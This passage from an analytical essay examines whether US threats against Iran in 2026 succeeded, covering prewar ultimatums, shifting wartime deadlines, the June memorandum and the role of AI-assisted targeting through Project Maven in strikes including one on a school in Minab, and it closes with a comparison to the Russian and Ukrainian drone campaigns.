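In 2026 the United States repeatedly threatened Iran, first in peacetime and then during a war in which American forces used AI to help choose targets. Sechser's dataset excludes threats between states that are already fighting, so only the threats before 28 February clearly count as compellent threats under its rules. The later ones need separate treatment.

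### The threats before the attack

The dispute was mainly about uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for power stations but can also produce material for a bomb. After Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent purity, which takes little further work to raise to the 90 percent used in weapons. The United States and Iran held talks in 2025, but these collapsed in June when Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

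Trump began threatening new strikes in January 2026, while Iranian security forces were killing thousands of protesters. On 19 February he said that "really bad things" would happen without a deal, and that 10 to 15 days should be enough to reach one. American carriers, warships and jets were gathering in the region. Hunnicutt and Spetalnick (2026) report in *Trump warns Iran of ‘bad things’ if no deal made* that Washington wanted Iran to give up uranium enrichment entirely, abandon its long-range missiles, stop supporting armed groups abroad and stop using force against protesters.

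Iran would discuss only the nuclear programme. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that on 9 February Iran's atomic energy chief had offered to dilute its most highly enriched uranium, and that a deputy foreign minister had told the BBC that Iran would consider other compromises in return for sanctions relief. Iran also warned the United Nations that if it were attacked, it would treat American bases in the region as legitimate targets. The two sides publicly disagreed about what the United States was demanding. On 20 February Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment in the latest talks. Fortune (2026) noted that this differed from what American officials had said.

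Negotiators met again in Geneva on 26 February. Oman's foreign minister, who mediated, spoke of "significant progress" and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week, according to WYSU's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Iranian state television said Iran would keep enriching uranium and would not send its stockpile abroad.

The United States and Israel attacked two days later, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Trump had set his deadline nine days before the attack, so neither of the two periods he gave had run out.

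Under Sechser's rules the threat failed, because Iran's offer to dilute some uranium fell well short of the main demands. But this failure is weaker evidence than most of how much Iran would have conceded, because the attack came with time left and more talks planned. Trump may have decided that Iran would never agree, or he may have meant to attack no matter what it offered.

### Deadlines during the war

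Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the waterway between Iran and Oman, which had been open before the war and carried a fifth of all traded oil. American demands changed as a result. On 6 March Trump said he would accept only "unconditional surrender". By 21 March he was threatening to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the strait.

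Bedayn (2026), in *Trump has delayed several deadlines for Iran*, records how that ultimatum moved:

| Date of Trump's statement | New deadline | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 23 March | Trump postponed the strikes for five days, citing productive talks |
| 23 March | End of that week | Trump gave Iran ten more days |
| 26 March | 6 April | Trump moved the deadline by a day |
| 5 April | 7 April, 8 p.m. in Washington | The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire |

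The threats grew as the deadlines slipped. On 30 March Trump added oil wells, Kharg Island and possibly desalination plants to the list of targets, and on 5 April he added bridges. On 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight".

Iran conceded nothing for most of this period. It rejected a 15-point American proposal, and its Revolutionary Guards repeated their ban on shipping to and from the ports of its enemies' allies, according to Reuters' *Trump extends deadline for striking Iranian energy plants to April 7* (2026). Iran also threatened to close a second shipping lane, the Bab el-Mandeb at the mouth of the Red Sea, according to DW's *Trump gives Iran more time to reopen Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

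The outcome of the final deadline is harder to judge. Shortly before it expired, both governments accepted a ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated, and Trump announced that Iran would open the strait at once. Iran's first concession came just after the most extreme threat. But Trump also called Iran's own ten-point plan, which included sanctions relief and reparations, a workable basis for negotiation. Within two days Iran was again stopping ships, citing Israeli attacks on Lebanon. At most, the threat got Iran to exchange a promise it barely began to keep for a pause in the bombing.

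Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the next day the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports.

### What the June memorandum gave each side

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June that declared the war over. Its text, in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), contains little of what Washington had demanded in February:

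| American demand in February | June memorandum |
|---|---|
| End uranium enrichment | The two sides will discuss enrichment in talks on a final deal |
| Give up long-range missiles | No mention |
| Stop supporting armed groups | No mention, though both sides' allies are to stop fighting |
| Stop using force against protesters | No mention, and each side promises not to interfere in the other's internal affairs |

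Iran promised to let commercial ships through the strait, free of charge for 60 days. The United States promised to lift the blockade within 30 days, allow Iranian oil sales, release frozen funds and help draw up a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal.

Iran also reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons, and agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium. At a minimum, the uranium would be diluted inside Iran under international supervision, which is close to what Iran had offered before the war.

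The United States and Iran showed signs of flexibility on enrichment. According to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026), Trump suggested in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension instead of a permanent ban, while Iran was open to a shorter suspension. If they had agreed on a length in between, the United States could have claimed a real concession.

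### Threats after the ceasefire broke down

Within two weeks of the truce, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Trump also threatened to resume the war if there was no final deal, although the memorandum ruled out threats of force. This threat is hard to classify. A researcher could treat it as a new peacetime threat, because the war was officially over, or as part of a war that had only paused.

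Fighting resumed on 8 July. The Washington Institute's *Changing Iran’s Coercive Calculus Requires More Than Massing U.S. Forces* describes how Iran attacked ships on a route along Oman's coast to punish Oman for rejecting Iran's plans to charge for passage. American forces struck Iranian missiles, drones and small boats, and Iran struck bases hosting American personnel in several countries. On 13 July the United States restored the full blockade and cancelled its permission for Iran to sell oil.

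In early August Trump said that Iran faced its "last chance before decapitation". He was still pursuing talks at the request of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other countries, according to AFP's *Trump Says Iran Facing 'Last Chance Before Decapitation'* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry denied that talks were taking place. On 19 August Trump turned to economic pressure and promised "Economic Warfare and Isolation on an unprecedented scale".

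By the end of October, Vice President JD Vance had written to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, proposing direct talks. Rezaei called the letter a sign of Iran's "strength and victory", and Araghchi said he saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Trump's party lost the midterm elections on 3 November, and Vance blamed the war for the loss.

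American policy then changed direction twice in a month. On 9 November, Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that intensified diplomacy might avert another round of fighting. Three days later, Trump said he did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. The Arms Control Association thought Trump was unlikely to escalate. But by 24 November, according to Khatib's (2026) Arabic report for Alhurra, he had given Iran until the end of the year to reach an agreement or face large-scale strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail* reported that he also threatened to sink vessels that challenged the blockade. The deadline for an agreement had not passed as of early December.

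### What AI did, and the strike on Minab

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. The software company Palantir now supplies the Maven system, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, suggests targets, and helps staff match weapons to them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

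That is about one target every 86 seconds, but the figure does not show how much time the software saved. The United States had been gathering forces for weeks, so its planners had presumably listed many fixed sites in advance. Several teams can also review targets at the same time.

Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, which would make Maven a targeting tool rather than an autonomous weapon. But his statement does not show how closely anyone checked each target.

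One American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

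These accounts could all be partly true. An old database might have listed the school as military, the software might have passed that entry on, and an officer with hundreds of targets to approve might not have checked a recent image. In that case, the software would have worked as designed but still contributed to the deaths, because it set a pace that left no time to catch the error. But planners working by hand from the same old list could have made the same mistake. Determining what happened would require records of how the school became a target and who checked it.

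Mistakes like this can also weaken coercion by weakening assurances. If Iranian leaders thought that American strikes hit schools regardless of what Iran did, they would have less reason to give in to the threat of more strikes.

### Why Iran did not comply

A lack of military power does not explain the result. In *Reversal of Fortunes*, Makovsky, Hannah and colleagues (2026) count many major American and Israeli successes in 38 days of combat. But bombing could not easily achieve what the United States wanted. Iran is believed to keep its enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In November, international inspectors still had no access to the tunnels but reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. Air strikes alone also could not reopen the strait, because a few surviving drones can be enough to frighten off shipowners.

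Iran's leaders had good reason to believe the threat in February. The United States had bombed them eight months earlier and was visibly preparing to do so again. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thought they probably expected to stay in power despite any air strikes, as Saddam Hussein had expected to in 2003. The government did stay in power through at least the first nine months of the war, although Khamenei did not survive.

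Trump postponed the threat to Iran's power plants three times in two weeks, which may have made it less believable. But he was already bombing the country and had carried out his previous threat early. Iranian records might one day show which of these facts mattered more to Iran's leaders.

The size of the demands was probably a larger obstacle. Two days before the war, *For Iran's Regime, Better to Take a Beating than Capitulate* (Goudsouzian and al-Marashi, 2026) argued that backing down can be more dangerous than standing firm when a regime's survival is at stake. Missiles were among Iran's main means of retaliation, so giving them up would have left it more exposed to the next demand. This fits both Haun's and Sechser's explanations of why weak states refuse.

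When the United States left missiles and armed groups out of the memorandum, Iran signed. That seems to support the argument about the size of the demands, but much else had changed since February. Iran had new leaders, a damaged military and a blockaded coast, and the United States was offering far more in return.

Assurances were weak throughout. The United States had bombed Iran twice during rounds of negotiation. In April Mojtaba Ferdousi Pour, the head of Iran's mission in Cairo, told a news agency that Iran would end the war only "with guarantees that we won't be attacked again". He may have been bargaining, but Iran's written proposals had also asked for security guarantees.

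In the memorandum, each side promised not to attack or threaten the other, and the Security Council was to endorse the final deal in a binding resolution. Talks on the remaining issues would begin only once the ceasefire, the reopening of the strait and the first economic relief were under way. Pauly and Haun recommend steps of this kind. But Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the memorandum did not bind his country, and Trump was soon threatening force again. Iran's attacks on shipping gave Washington little reason to trust Iran's promises either.

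Iran's leaders were also unusually willing to accept suffering. Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* notes that many of them fought in the long stalemate of the Iran–Iraq War, when Rezaei commanded the Revolutionary Guards. By some estimates, the government killed more than 10,000 protesters in January. A government willing to do that to its own people may not concede much to spare them power cuts. Killing senior officials also opened posts for men like Rezaei, who may be harder to coerce than the people they replaced.

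Finally, Iran could put pressure on the United States. Closing the strait drove up fuel prices, and by November the Pentagon estimated that the war had cost $48.3 billion. Lowenstein (2026), in *Assessing the US-Iran MOU and Prospects for Negotiations*, argues that the memorandum's terms reflected Trump's urgent need for economic and political relief. In the bargaining model, a higher cost of war makes a coercer more cautious, and American demands did shrink between February and June.

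Iran therefore used coercion too, and fairly successfully for a few weeks. Its threats to ships helped it win an end to the blockade and permission to sell oil, but it lost both in July when it tried to force Oman to accept its terms for the strait. Iran may also have had help finding targets. The Washington Institute cites Western assessments that Iranian strikes became more precise, and thinks Russian and Chinese intelligence probably contributed.

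### Whether the pressure worked

An American official quoted in The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026) presented the memorandum as a success that would open the strait immediately and commit Iran to destroying its enriched uranium. Reopening the strait was a gain when measured against Trump's ultimatum of 21 March, but compared with the situation in February, it only undid a consequence of the war.

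The Atlantic Council analysis, published in August, argues that pressure will work if the United States is patient. It credits sanctions with bringing Iran to the 2015 agreement, after oil exports fell from about 2.2 million barrels a day in 2011 to less than 1 million in 2013. After Trump reimposed sanctions, Iran's foreign currency reserves dropped from at least $120 billion to $15 billion in 2019. According to the analysis, Iran would almost certainly have had to negotiate if Trump had won a second consecutive term. Nobody can test that claim, and Iran responded to the sanctions by enriching more uranium. The argument is also mainly about pressure on banking and oil shipments, so even if it is right, fast air strikes would deserve little of the credit.

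Other analysts think the whole approach failed. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Washington kept assuming military pressure alone would make Iran capitulate, and that each new round of fighting was more likely to teach Iran to wait. Makovsky and colleagues, who regard the military campaign as a success, still call the memorandum a set of strategic defeats for the United States. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* compares the memorandum with the interim deal that preceded the 2015 agreement. The interim deal required Iran to dilute half of its 20 percent enriched uranium at once, while the memorandum only required it to keep its nuclear programme as it was.

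The critics disagree about whether the United States should have fought harder or not fought at all, but they agree that it got little of what it demanded. The record supports them, since by early December Iran had not accepted a permanent end to enrichment, given up its missiles or let inspectors see its stockpile.

The United States could find and strike targets very quickly, and Iran still did not comply, so fast targeting is not enough to make a threat succeed. This single case cannot show what the Maven targeting software contributed, because nobody knows how the confrontation would have gone without it. With slower targeting, Iran might have kept more missiles and conceded even less. Slower targeting might also have made the war look more expensive to Trump, and led him to demand less in February or give the talks more time. There is no public evidence that Maven influenced his demands.

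The prewar threat is also a poor test of whether fear of AI-enabled targeting makes governments give in, because Iran had not yet experienced strikes at that speed. The threats since July are a better test, since Iran now knows what American forces can do. These threats had not produced an agreement by early December, but governments that remain defiant after months of bombing are the least likely to yield to more of it.

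### The Russian and Ukrainian drone campaigns

Russia and Ukraine have been trying to coerce each other with long-range drones for much longer. Both campaigns are mainly punishment, although they also have military purposes, such as reducing fuel supplies and using up air defence missiles.

Most of these drones have little autonomy. Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed normally flies by satellite navigation to coordinates entered before launch. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described newer Russian drones with cameras and processors that could help them recognise targets. Ukraine's security service said that when some of its drones lost their signal during the June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, AI software took over and flew them along planned routes. In each case people had chosen what to attack, so these drones were not autonomous weapons in the strict sense.

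The attacks grew much larger, and Russia launched more than 800 drones in one night in September 2025. Ukrainians endured long power cuts, and Russia restricted petrol exports after Ukrainian strikes on its refineries, but neither government gave up its main war aims that year.

The closest either side came to a concession was in March 2025, when American mediators got Russia and Ukraine to agree to stop attacking energy facilities for 30 days. Each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement, and it lapsed in April. Fear of further damage may have contributed to the agreement, but both governments also wanted to look cooperative to Trump. The agreement only paused the punishment itself and didn't require either side to give up territory.
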